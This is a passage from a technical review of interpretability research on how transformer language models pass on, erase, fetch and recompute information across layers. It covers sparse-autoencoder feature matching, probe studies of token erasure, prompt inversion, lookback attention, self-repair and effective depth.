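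This seems to contradict Balcells and colleagues, who found that turnover in GPT-2 was highest in the late layers. However, the two studies used different models and matched features with different strictness. Laptev and colleagues accepted the most similar predecessor as long as it was active, with no minimum similarity, while Balcells and colleagues required a correlation of 0.95. A late feature that changes a little at every layer would count as inherited under the first standard but new under the second.

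Laptev and colleagues tested the links by removing a predecessor's direction and checking whether the later feature switched off. It switched off more often when they removed the most similar predecessor than when they removed one chosen at random from the five most similar, so similarity of direction is evidence of a causal link. When a feature had active predecessors in several places, removing any one of them had less effect.

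Such features are the subject of Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They worked with triples: a feature s in the stream after layer 7 of Pythia-160M, a feature u in the output of layer 8's MLP, and a feature t in the stream after layer 8. To find triples in which s and u matter jointly, they scored

interaction = (average of t when s and u are both active − average when s is active − average when u is active + overall average) / spread of t

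The score is high when s and u together predict more of t than the sum of their separate contributions. Next, u was removed from the MLP's output at tokens where s and u were both active, and the effect counted as strong if t changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect. In 88% of those, neither s nor u had a cosine of 0.7 or more with t, and even with a threshold of 0.4, the figure was 62%, so comparing directions misses most of the links. A high cosine is still a fairly reliable sign of a link, since 70% of the triples where u and t had a cosine of at least 0.7 had a strong effect.

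The experiment gives less direct evidence that the old feature, s, is necessary, because it removed u and only required s to be active. For this, Droste and colleagues rely on the interaction score and a smaller test in which they removed s and measured u. In 92% of 4,096 top-ranked pairs, u changed by at least two standard deviations, so the MLP's update often depends on a feature that was already in the stream. The count of triples also overstates the variety of the links, because one strong pair of u and t can appear with many different s.

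Similarity of direction identified strong effects better in a larger model, Gemma-3-4B. The test covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples between layers 21 and 22 and found 12,139 strong effects. In 54% of these, both cosines were below 0.7. A simple ranking by the similarity of u and t recovered 68% of the strong effects.

### How much of the turnover comes from the dictionaries

Suppose the residual stream at the last token of "northeastern" contains a region feature of strength 4 and a place-name feature of strength 3. An SAE limited to two latents includes both in its description. The next layer then adds a feature of strength 5 for the prediction "city" and leaves the other two unchanged. The SAE's two latents are now "city" and "region", so the place-name feature seems to have disappeared, although a linear probe would still detect it at full strength.

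Real SAEs allow more latents to be active at once, but the limit still affects which features they learn. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares pairs of SAEs for Gemini that have the same number of features but different limits on how many can be active at once. If a cosine of at least 0.7 counts as a match, 76% of features matched between dictionaries of 512 features, 72% with 4,096 features, and 50% with 32,768. Both SAEs in each pair read the same layer, so the difference in sparsity alone left between about a quarter and half of the features without a match. Different random starting points can add further differences.

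Turnover between layers is hard to interpret without knowing how many features match between two dictionaries trained on the same layer. If 70% matched within a layer and 45% matched between neighbouring layers, a rough correction would estimate that the model passes on 45/70, or 64%, of its features. (These numbers are invented, and the correction assumes that random differences in training are independent of real changes between layers.) Balcells and colleagues had only one SAE per layer, so they could not calculate this baseline for GPT-2, and the published rates for Gemini are for a different model and use a different criterion.

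Better dictionaries would probably reduce the turnover but not eliminate it, because concept directions found without a dictionary also change from layer to layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* computes each direction as a difference between average activations, a method with no limit on active features and no competition between latents, and finds that the directions still rotate.

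## What is overwritten at a position, and what can still be fetched from earlier ones

Once the model has assembled "northeastern" and has to predict "city", the identity of the last fragment, "astern", is of little use. It might even hurt the prediction, since text that follows the word "astern" is usually about ships. This is a reason to overwrite information about the input token at its own position, but keeping it may be useful because later positions can retrieve it through attention.

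### From the current token to the next one

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, described these two demands and measured their effects. They trained the same six-layer transformer on three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in hidden words as BERT does, and translating. They sorted the vectors from each layer into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a vector's cluster gives about the token at its position.

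In the next-word model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token rose. The fall was much smaller in the translation model, whose top layer passes its vectors to a second network instead of predicting a word. The fill-in model first lost information about the current token, then regained it in the top two layers, apparently from the surrounding words.

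A cluster label gives only coarse information about a vector. The fall shows that vectors for the same token no longer lie close together, but a better decoder might still recover the token.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, found that the changeover in Gemma-2-2B came at around layer 17 of 26 across 1,000 Wikipedia passages. This model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the logit lens can show both the input token and the one the model is about to predict. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B switched in a similar way at other depths.

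Individual tokens differ a good deal. In the phrase "musical chord into the intensities", the lens showed "chord" or "chords" at the second word up to layer 10, mostly "itself" from layer 11 to 17, and "into" from layer 18. At the first word it showed "musical" all the way to layer 20 and then "instrument", a reasonable guess at the next word. ("Itself" turned up at several other positions too, so it probably reflects the lens more than the model.)

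Lys and colleagues think that the residual connection causes interference, because it keeps adding the current token to a vector that should represent the next one. As a remedy they shrink the old stream before adding a block's output:

h(l+1) = α · h(l) + block output, with α between 0 and 1

They tested this on small GPT-2-style models with 12 layers. When the model could learn where to shrink the stream, it learned to do so at the last layer, and its benchmark scores rose slightly, from 28.46 to 28.75 on one test and from 34.74 to 35.50 on another. This is weak evidence for interference, because the factor α shrinks everything in the stream, including what earlier layers have computed about the next word. Also, when the experimenters chose the layer themselves, shrinking worked best at the first layer, long before the model would have formed much of a prediction.

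### Fragments that become unreadable early

Feucht and colleagues found that information about particular input tokens is lost much earlier than the need to predict would explain, since that need alone should cause a gradual loss affecting every token. For every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, they trained linear probes to take the vector at one position and identify the current token, the next one, or one of the previous three. The training text was a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile.

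They tested the probes on prompts about well-known subjects that the model completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama-2-7B. At most positions, the probes could still read the current and previous tokens well into the network. At the last token of a subject's name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", their accuracy on both tokens dropped sharply within the first layers. The same happened in both models at the last token of names and multi-token words in Wikipedia articles.

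The first and middle tokens of a name did not show the drop. Single-token subjects did not show it either, and the token before them remained readable almost 100% of the time. The loss therefore seems to depend on whether the model has just finished combining several tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites "Star" and "Wars" as it forms a representation of the film series, and they call the loss a footprint of that process.

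Having seen too few names in training probably doesn't explain why the probes failed on the last tokens of names, because they should then have failed on the first and middle tokens as well. Short sequences from the subjects were also about as common in the training sample as sequences from elsewhere in the prompts.

The model may instead store the fragments along different directions at word endings, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Each probe had to work for all the tokens at its layer, most of which do not end a multi-token word, so it would miss fragments stored this way. A probe trained only on word endings could test this.

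### An erasure score, worked through on "Calgary"

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for how strongly a model treats a sequence of tokens as a unit. Let drop(t, i) be the probability that the probe gives the correct token at place t + i after layer 1, minus the probability it gives that token after layer 9. For a sequence of n tokens,

score = (drops for tokens inside the sequence − drops for tokens outside it) / (1 + 2n)

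The sum includes the drops for the two preceding tokens at every position, plus the drop for the last position's own token. Llama-2-7B splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary", so the sum has seven drops. The values below are invented for the sentence "They moved to Calgary".

| Position | Token the probe must name | Inside "Calgary"? | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal | moved | no | 0.1 |
| Cal | to | no | 0.1 |
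| g | to | no | 0.1 |
| g | Cal | yes | 0.2 |
| ary | Cal | yes | 0.7 |
| ary | g | yes | 0.9 |
| ary | ary | yes | 0.8 |

The score is (2.6 − 0.3) / 7, or about 0.33. For the incomplete sequence "g" + "ary", the two losses of "Cal" lower the score to (1.7 − 1.0) / 5 = 0.14. An algorithm that always picks the highest-scoring sequence first would therefore keep "Calgary" whole.

The score evidently mixes erasure with the arrival of information from earlier words. In a two-token word, only two of the five drops are inside the word, so erasure alone can give at most 2/5. But "dramatic", which Llama-2-7B splits into two tokens, scored 0.582 in one passage. By the formula, the rest must have come from negative drops outside the word, meaning that the tokens before "dramatic" became easier to read between layers 1 and 9.

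To recover each model's implicit vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues divided 500 Wikipedia articles into high-scoring sequences and kept those that occurred more than once. This gave about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, including "North Dakota" and "northernmost". Multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the list, but it contained only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles and 1.6% of the names. For Llama-3-8B, the list contained 0.1% or less of each. Many of its sequences were longer expressions such as "gold medalists" and "may refer to:", possibly because the model's tokenizer has four times as many entries and splits fewer words.

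The low recall is probably due more to the score than to the models. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B could repeat most multi-token words from a single vector, so it represents far more words than the score identifies.

### Why different prompts give different vectors

The results on erasure seem to conflict with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts practically never give the same final vector. If "astern" has vanished from its own position, how can the vector there still identify the whole prompt? The proof itself does not depend on what the model stores or uses:

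1. Take two different prompts, and let f(θ) be the squared distance between their final vectors when the model's weights are θ. If all the model's components are smooth enough (in mathematical terms, real-analytic), then so is f.
2. A function of this kind is either zero for all θ or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw practically never hits.
3. To exclude the first case, one needs a single choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, it is enough to pass that token's embedding straight through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the end.
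4. Random initial weights therefore avoid the bad set with probability one. Gradient descent can stretch and bend the distribution of possible weights, but it can't squash that distribution onto a set of measure zero.

The result holds for all pairs of prompts at once because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) stresses that the argument needs this finiteness. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that normalisation and many matrix multiplications map different vectors to the same result, so different inputs could easily collide if any vectors could serve as input. The proof also doesn't establish how far apart two vectors are, so they might differ only in the sixth decimal place.

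### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. Because of the causal mask, the first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position in turn.

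Suppose the prompt is "northeastern". By the fourth position, SIPIT has already recovered "n", "ort" and "he" from the vectors at their own positions. It only has to find which fourth token gives the observed vector when the model processes it after those three. This works if the vector at "astern" differs even slightly from what every other token would have produced, whether or not it contains a readable copy of any fragment.

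The conflict is only apparent, because SIPIT gets the vectors at every position and can run the model any number of times, which neither a linear probe nor an attention head can do. Erasure can therefore affect what the model computes even though no information is lost in principle.

SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, including some made of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying candidate tokens in random order took over an hour. SIPIT is faster because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. In versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from its last vector alone.

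The slower method of Słowikowski and Majewski made most of its errors on common function words and recovered words with more content almost perfectly. Function words lie in crowded parts of GPT-2's embedding table, where the search can easily choose a neighbouring token instead. One wrong token affects everything after it, because the search conditions each later position on the tokens it has already chosen.

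In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a nonlinear decoder to reconstruct a Wikipedia passage from only the vector at its last token. This method falls between a linear probe and a search. A small network turned the vector into several input embeddings for a second language model, which then generated the reconstruction. The decoder recovered roughly half of the words in 16-token passages.

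The decoder recovered mainly the topic. For a passage about submissions to the 37th Academy Awards that mentioned 18 films, it wrote about the 80th awards and 14 films. With Llama-3.1-8B, the word-overlap score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, and the topic score fell more slowly. Some of this recovery comes from the decoder's knowledge of how Wikipedia articles usually go. But performance collapsed when Zhao and colleagues paired vectors with unrelated passages in training, so the decoder must have relied on the vectors.

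In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery was best at around layers 10 to 15. By those layers in the closely related Llama-3-8B, the linear probes could no longer recover the fragments at word endings. The comparison is loose, because the passages broke off at arbitrary points and often didn't end with a multi-token word. But it suggests that a vector can keep much of the preceding text in a form that a nonlinear decoder can read better than a linear probe can.

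### When earlier positions stop mattering

Even complete erasure at "astern", the last token of "northeastern", would not change the vectors at "n", "ort" and "he". Attention can still read them if the model has to copy the word exactly. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes two kinds of attention head that do this copying. One copies text token by token. The other copies the meaning of a whole word and is important for translation, where copying the exact tokens doesn't help.

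Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how far up the layers the model still depends on earlier positions. They left the current position alone and changed the vectors at all the earlier ones, in two main ways. "Freezing" gives every layer above layer k the earlier positions' vectors from layer k. The harsher method replaces the vectors at layer k with random ones of the same length, or shuffles the numbers within each vector, and lets the later layers process the result.

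They used four 32-layer models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llemma-7B, which specialises in mathematics. The table shows roughly how early they could make each change without hurting performance.

| Task | Model | Freezing is harmless from | Random or shuffled vectors are harmless from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | layer 15 | layers 20 to 25 |
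| Sums with single digits | Llemma-7B | layer 16 | layer 29 |
| Questions about a passage | Llama-2-7B | layer 20 | layers 25 to 27 |
| Questions about a passage | Yi-6B | layer 25 | never |
| Questions about a passage | Mistral-7B | layer 30 | never |
| News summaries | Llama-2-7B | layer 20 | never |

The gap between the last two columns covers the layers where the model still reads earlier positions but updating them no longer helps. For capitals, these are about layers 15 to 20, where random vectors do harm but vectors from layer 15 work just as well as updated ones. By layer 15, the earlier positions have finished most of the computation that later positions need, and later updates to them can do little damage.

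Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" in a question about Italy's capital. When they did this in the lower two thirds of the layers, the model answered "Paris". In the top third, the swap had no effect and the model answered "Rome", presumably because attention had already copied the needed information to the end of the question.

One proposal is that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it internally. This fits questions with a short factual answer well, but the other tasks less well. Skipping attention entirely in the upper layers reduced performance on the sums to chance, regardless of the layer where skipping began, perhaps because every digit and sign affects the result. Mistral-7B needed up-to-date vectors for a passage through almost all of its layers.

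### Fetching a drink

When a model reads a story, it can't know which detail a later question will ask about. It could copy every detail forward, or leave each one where it is and mark it so that attention can find it later. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* gives evidence for the second strategy, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the paper, the model finds the answer as follows:

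1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Bob" and "bottle" carry a mark that each came first among the characters or objects. Those at "Carla" and "cup" carry a mark for second. The paper calls these marks ordering IDs, and they don't depend on the particular names.
2. Attention copies the marks of Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee", where they are found in layers 33 to 38. There they work as an address, next to coffee's own mark, "second drink".
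3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention copies the same two marks to the final position, which is a colon. There they work as a pointer.
4. A query made from the pointer matches the key made from the address, so attention looks back to "coffee" and fetches the mark "second drink". The colon holds this mark, but not yet the word, from about layer 34 to layer 52.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, this mark serves as a new pointer. Attention looks back to "coffee" again and this time fetches the word.

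The best evidence comes from patching the vector at the colon. The experimenters ran a second story in which Carla and the cup came first and the cup contained tea, then copied the colon's vector into the original run. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the vector already held the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied vector must have encoded something like "first drink", which was beer in the original story. The experimenters saw this pattern across 80 pairs of stories.

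A similar process seems to handle what one character can see. If the story doesn't say that Bob can observe Carla, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob thinks is in the cup. The experimenters patched vectors from a story where Bob can see her into one where he can't. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and the text after it changed the answer after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but both together did, as if an address and a pointer had to match. It is less certain what attention fetches in this case.

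The final fetch happens about 65% to 70% of the way through Llama-3-70B. The smaller models studied by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz stopped depending on earlier positions for capitals at a similar depth, but the tasks are too different to read much into the match.

### Longer lists

With only two characters, "first" and "second" are enough to tell them apart. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". They asked the model what Tim loves, but replaced the final vector with one from another run. That run asked about Ann, who came second in its list and loved pie. If the vector holds a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it holds the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it points directly to the answer, the model should say "pie".

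The models used all three methods. Position determined the answer near the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle of a 20-group list it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and the other two methods contributed more. Many of the answers that position didn't account for were items close to the right position, so the mark for position seems to become less precise in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

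The causal mask makes the direct pointer necessary for some questions. To answer "Who loves tea?" by looking up "tea", attention would have to find a copy of "tea" at the position of "Tim", but there can't be one because "tea" comes later in the sentence. The model has to find "tea" first, retrieve a pointer to "Tim" there, and follow it back.

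## Whether later layers compute the same meaning again

If attention can retrieve "coffee" from an earlier position at one layer, it can presumably do so again a few layers later. Probes alone can't show whether later layers compute a feature again, so the test is to remove the feature at one layer and see whether it reappears in later ones.

### Four reasons why a feature might come back

Suppose an experimenter removes the direction for "region" from the vector at "city" in "Boston is a northeastern city" after layer 10. At layer 20, a probe finds the "region" feature at "city" again.

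| Reason | What happened at "city" | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Second copy | The stream also held the information along another direction, and a later block converted it | Train a new probe immediately after the removal |
| Fresh read | A later attention head fetched the information from "astern" | Block later attention to earlier positions |
| New computation | A later MLP inferred it from something else in the vector, such as the fact that the sentence is about Boston | Remove what later MLPs write along that direction |
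| Normalisation | The removal shortened the vector, so rescaling enlarged whatever faint trace remained | Keep the scaling factor from the intact run |

A later layer derives the feature again when it does a fresh read or a new computation. This might happen in every ordinary run, or only when something is missing. Most experiments look for later components whose output changes after a removal, so they would miss a component that writes the feature whether or not the earlier copy is there.

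The J-space experiments in Claude came close to the full test, because clamping the lens coordinates blocked most of the effect of swapping the rest of a concept's vector. Most other experiments track the score of the predicted token, which is easier to measure than a feature.

### When later components make up for a missing one

Researchers speak of self-repair when later components compensate for one that an experimenter has removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each block's importance in two ways:

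- The direct effect is what the block's own output adds to the logit of the likeliest next token. To calculate it, one applies the unembedding to that output alone.
- The total effect is how far the logit falls when the experimenter substitutes the block's output from a different prompt and lets the later layers run.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer's output was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because a removal can also disrupt later layers. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual. In the middle layers, changes like this restored about 70% of the lost logit.

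Much of that recovery involves no new computation. Late MLPs in this model often lower the score of the most likely token. If an attention block adds 1 to the score and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the attention block also stops the subtraction. The score then falls by only 0.3, so 70% of the loss seems to have been repaired. After removals at layer 23, where the response was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLPs that subtracted less, while later attention blocks accounted for more of the response after removals in the early layers. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the missing features also return when the score recovers.

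Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole blocks, and used ordinary text from the Pile. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head eliminates its direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Experiments have found self-repair in many later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the removal.

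Normalisation alone can cause part of this. Let S be the factor that divides the final vector in the intact run and S′ the factor after the removal. If nothing else changes,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · old logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

A head's output often points partly the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream vector and makes S′ smaller than S. With an old logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, although no component has responded to the removal. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair even in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only normalisation comes after a head.

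They estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of the self-repair in another. They warn that such ratios are unstable, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Much of the repair by MLPs came from a few neurons that subtracted less than before. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons involved also varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

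Backup heads are better evidence that later layers do a fresh read. In sentences where the model has to repeat one of two names, certain heads copy the right name to the end. When an experimenter removes them, backup heads in later layers do the copying instead. Rushing and Nanda also gave the backup heads the stream that the earlier heads normally read. The backup heads then started copying names too, so both groups seem to respond to the same signal that a name is needed. This fits the idea that each layer corrects the errors that remain in the current stream. But the heads that attend to the previous token, and those that continue a repeated sequence, don't seem to have backups.

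### Neighbouring layers that undo each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared whole vectors instead of logits, measuring the cosine similarity between what each layer and the next add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Phi did not show it.

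The next experiment multiplied one layer's output by a factor between 0 and 2 before the next layer read it. The larger the output, the more strongly the next layer reversed it. When the factor was 0, removing the output, the next layer often wrote partly in the direction of the missing output instead of against it. This happened most in early layers. It looks like recomputation within a single layer, but Patrawala and colleagues caution that such a stream never occurs in normal use. A cosine between whole vectors also can't show which features came back.

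Even when nothing is removed, the next layer responds differently to different parts of a layer's output. Patrawala and colleagues examined the main directions in a layer's output and calculated how the next layer would respond to a small increase in each. For many directions it would cancel the increase completely, and for others it would enlarge it by about half. They suggest, but did not test, that a layer produces several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. At the last part of "1,808,202", for example, one layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove two of them.

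### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, intervened more crudely by deleting one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapping two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. This range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The last layers were also fragile, and in some models swapping the final two did similar damage. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

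From these results and others, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | The model fails without the first layer, and early attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probes for word sense do best in the middle layers, while predictions of the next token are still vague |
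| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way up |
| Residual sharpening | Remove what no longer helps the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens become common in the last few layers |

They describe the boundaries as approximate, and several stages may overlap in one layer.

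A model's prediction can stay the same after a layer is deleted, even if no later layer recomputes what was lost. Suppose ten layers each add 1 to the score of the right token, and its closest rival has a score of 7. Deleting one layer lowers the right token's score from 10 to 9, so the model still predicts it, although no later layer has changed its output. Lad and colleagues suggest that the residual stream lets many short computations run side by side, so losing one has little effect.

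The swaps provide somewhat better evidence that layers can perform each other's computations. In the middle of Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, an MLP that ran one layer early produced an output closer to the usual output of the layer it replaced than to its own. An MLP's output therefore depends heavily on what is already in the residual stream. This similarity disappeared in the later layers, which suggests that their MLPs are more specialised.

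The first layer is an exception. Deleting it is catastrophic, so later layers can't rebuild its contribution from what remains in the residual stream. Word sense also becomes harder to read after the middle layers, so these models don't seem to keep renewing it in the same form through the last layer.

### What the second half of the layers is for

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Most of these experiments used ten school maths problems. Later contributions changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, and much less when it was in the second half.

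They then skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping almost any layer in the second half had practically no effect on those tokens, although the same layers mattered as much as any others for predicting the current token. The late layers therefore help predict the current token but rarely produce anything that later positions use. If they were rebuilding the meaning of the input for later use, skipping them should have done more harm.

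Self-repair in late layers can still be consistent with these results, because a change in a few neurons may restore one token's score without changing the layer's total output much.

In a smaller Llama model, Csordás and colleagues replaced the vector at a single position with an average vector. In an arithmetic problem, doing this anywhere in the first half of the layers changed the answer, so later layers could not fully recreate what was lost. Doing it in the second half made little difference, presumably because the model had already copied what it needed. Later steps of the calculation did not depend on later layers. In tests on two larger sets of questions, problems with more steps did not use more depth either. This seems to conflict with the J-lens results for Claude Opus 4.5, where 21 appeared before 42 and 49, but the models and methods differ, so both findings may be right.

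One explanation is that deeper models do the same work in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B, and the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. The larger model seems to spread the same computation over more layers. Several neighbouring layers would then each add part of what one layer adds in the smaller model, which could easily look like repetition.

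Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the analysis to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The changeover came at about the same relative depth at every model size, and neither harder problems nor training for long written reasoning moved it much. But its position depended on the measure. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, one measure put it about 70% of the way up the layers and two others put it over 90%. One of the measures was also inconsistent across question sets, putting the changeover in a 28-layer model at layer 20 for one set, layer 1 for another and layer 24 for a third.

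*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in seven families of protein models, where much of the useful computation happens in a subset of the layers and the rest mostly make small refinements. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) contrasts such findings with theoretical work in which a transformer's depth limits the reasoning problems it can solve. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps, so the fixed pattern in large language models isn't inevitable.

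### Repeated writing treated as amplification

If several layers write the same feature, anyone explaining the model must decide whether to count this as one event or many. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that usually counts it as one.

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the stream at a single layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

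predicted MLP output at layer l = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

Here a(k) lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and D(k→l) contains the directions those features write at layer l. As in a crosscoder, a feature can have a different direction at each layer, so the method still works when directions drift between layers.

Ameisen and colleagues tested an 18-layer model on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a cross-layer transcoder, features at layer 1 that write to all later layers replaced that path. In a comparison of two feature graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. They call the repeated writing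 amplification, meaning that later MLPs read a feature that is already there and write more of it.

This makes the explanation much easier to read, but it assumes that what a feature reads at its first layer determines everything it writes to later layers. On the Copenhagen prompt, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two strengthened each other over several layers. If the model itself works this way, the Denmark feature could help restore the Copenhagen features after someone removes them at a middle layer. The cross-layer transcoder can't represent that, because it determines at layer 1 what the Copenhagen features write to later layers. Ameisen and colleagues mention this as a case where their tool may misrepresent the model's mechanism.

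Removing the Copenhagen direction at a middle layer would help show whether later layers compute it again. Later MLPs should stop writing the direction if they only amplify it, but it should return if they derive it from Denmark or from another position. The tool can't replace this experiment, because its predictions about such interventions get worse at layers further from the change. The predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after a change, and the errors grew considerably over the following layers.

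### Models that receive the input again

Some architectures give information about the input to deeper layers as well as to the first. If ordinary models used much of their capacity to preserve or rebuild that information, these designs ought to help.

Value residual connections are a simple example. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) adds the values from the first attention layer, V(1), to those of later layers. As *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) describes it, two coefficients control the mixture:

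new V(l) = λ₁ V(1) + λ₂ V(l)

The first layer reads the input embeddings directly, so its values, V(1), contain information about individual tokens before any context is added. Models with a connection from V(1) to later layers generally performed better than standard ones. When the placement of this connection was learned, it was used mainly in later layers, as we would expect if token information had become hard to access by then. But the connection also reduced attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention but contribute little content, and the improvement may have come from this reduction instead.

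*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), from Peking University and DeepSeek, describes Engram, a memory that retrieves stored vectors for short sequences of tokens so that the model doesn't have to compute them. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram outperformed a mixture-of-experts model (which sends each token through a few of many MLPs) with the same number of parameters and amount of computation. The paper attributes part of this improvement to early layers no longer having to reconstruct fixed expressions, which leaves more of the network for reasoning.

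This supports the idea that ordinary models use early layers to assemble words and names. It is weaker evidence about later layers, because building a representation once is different from rebuilding it. The memory also stores knowledge of its own, which could improve the results even if the memory saved no layers.

Hyper-connections give a model several parallel residual streams, so one could in principle preserve the input while another builds up the prediction. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found little sign of this division in small language models with four streams. One stream supplied most of what the blocks read and received most of what they wrote. From layer 4 onwards, it also held most of the features a crosscoder found. The streams exchanged little information after the earliest layers, and preventing most of the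 exchange left the medium model's perplexity about the same (25.93 instead of 26.22).

A separate channel for the input may still be useful despite the collapse. All four streams start as identical copies, so nothing gives them different roles at first. When Alimaskina and colleagues let each stream scale the input slightly differently, the imbalance shrank and perplexity improved to 25.65.

### Looped models

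A looped model runs the same group of layers many times. Many use input injection, which adds the input, or the output of a few initial layers (the prelude), to the residual stream before every pass. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains that without injection, the input's influence fades as the passes continue. On a regression task, a model without injection got worse as soon as it ran for more passes than in training.

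Later results are mixed:

- *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reports that its model failed to train without any injection.
- In *Closing the Loop* (2026), injecting the token embeddings at every pass raised the training loss from 1.78 to about 1.90. None of these models took any further tests.
- *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) tested models with 730 million parameters and found that injection helped mainly on tasks that depend on details in the prompt. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) adds that the same kind of injection hurt multi-step quantitative reasoning.
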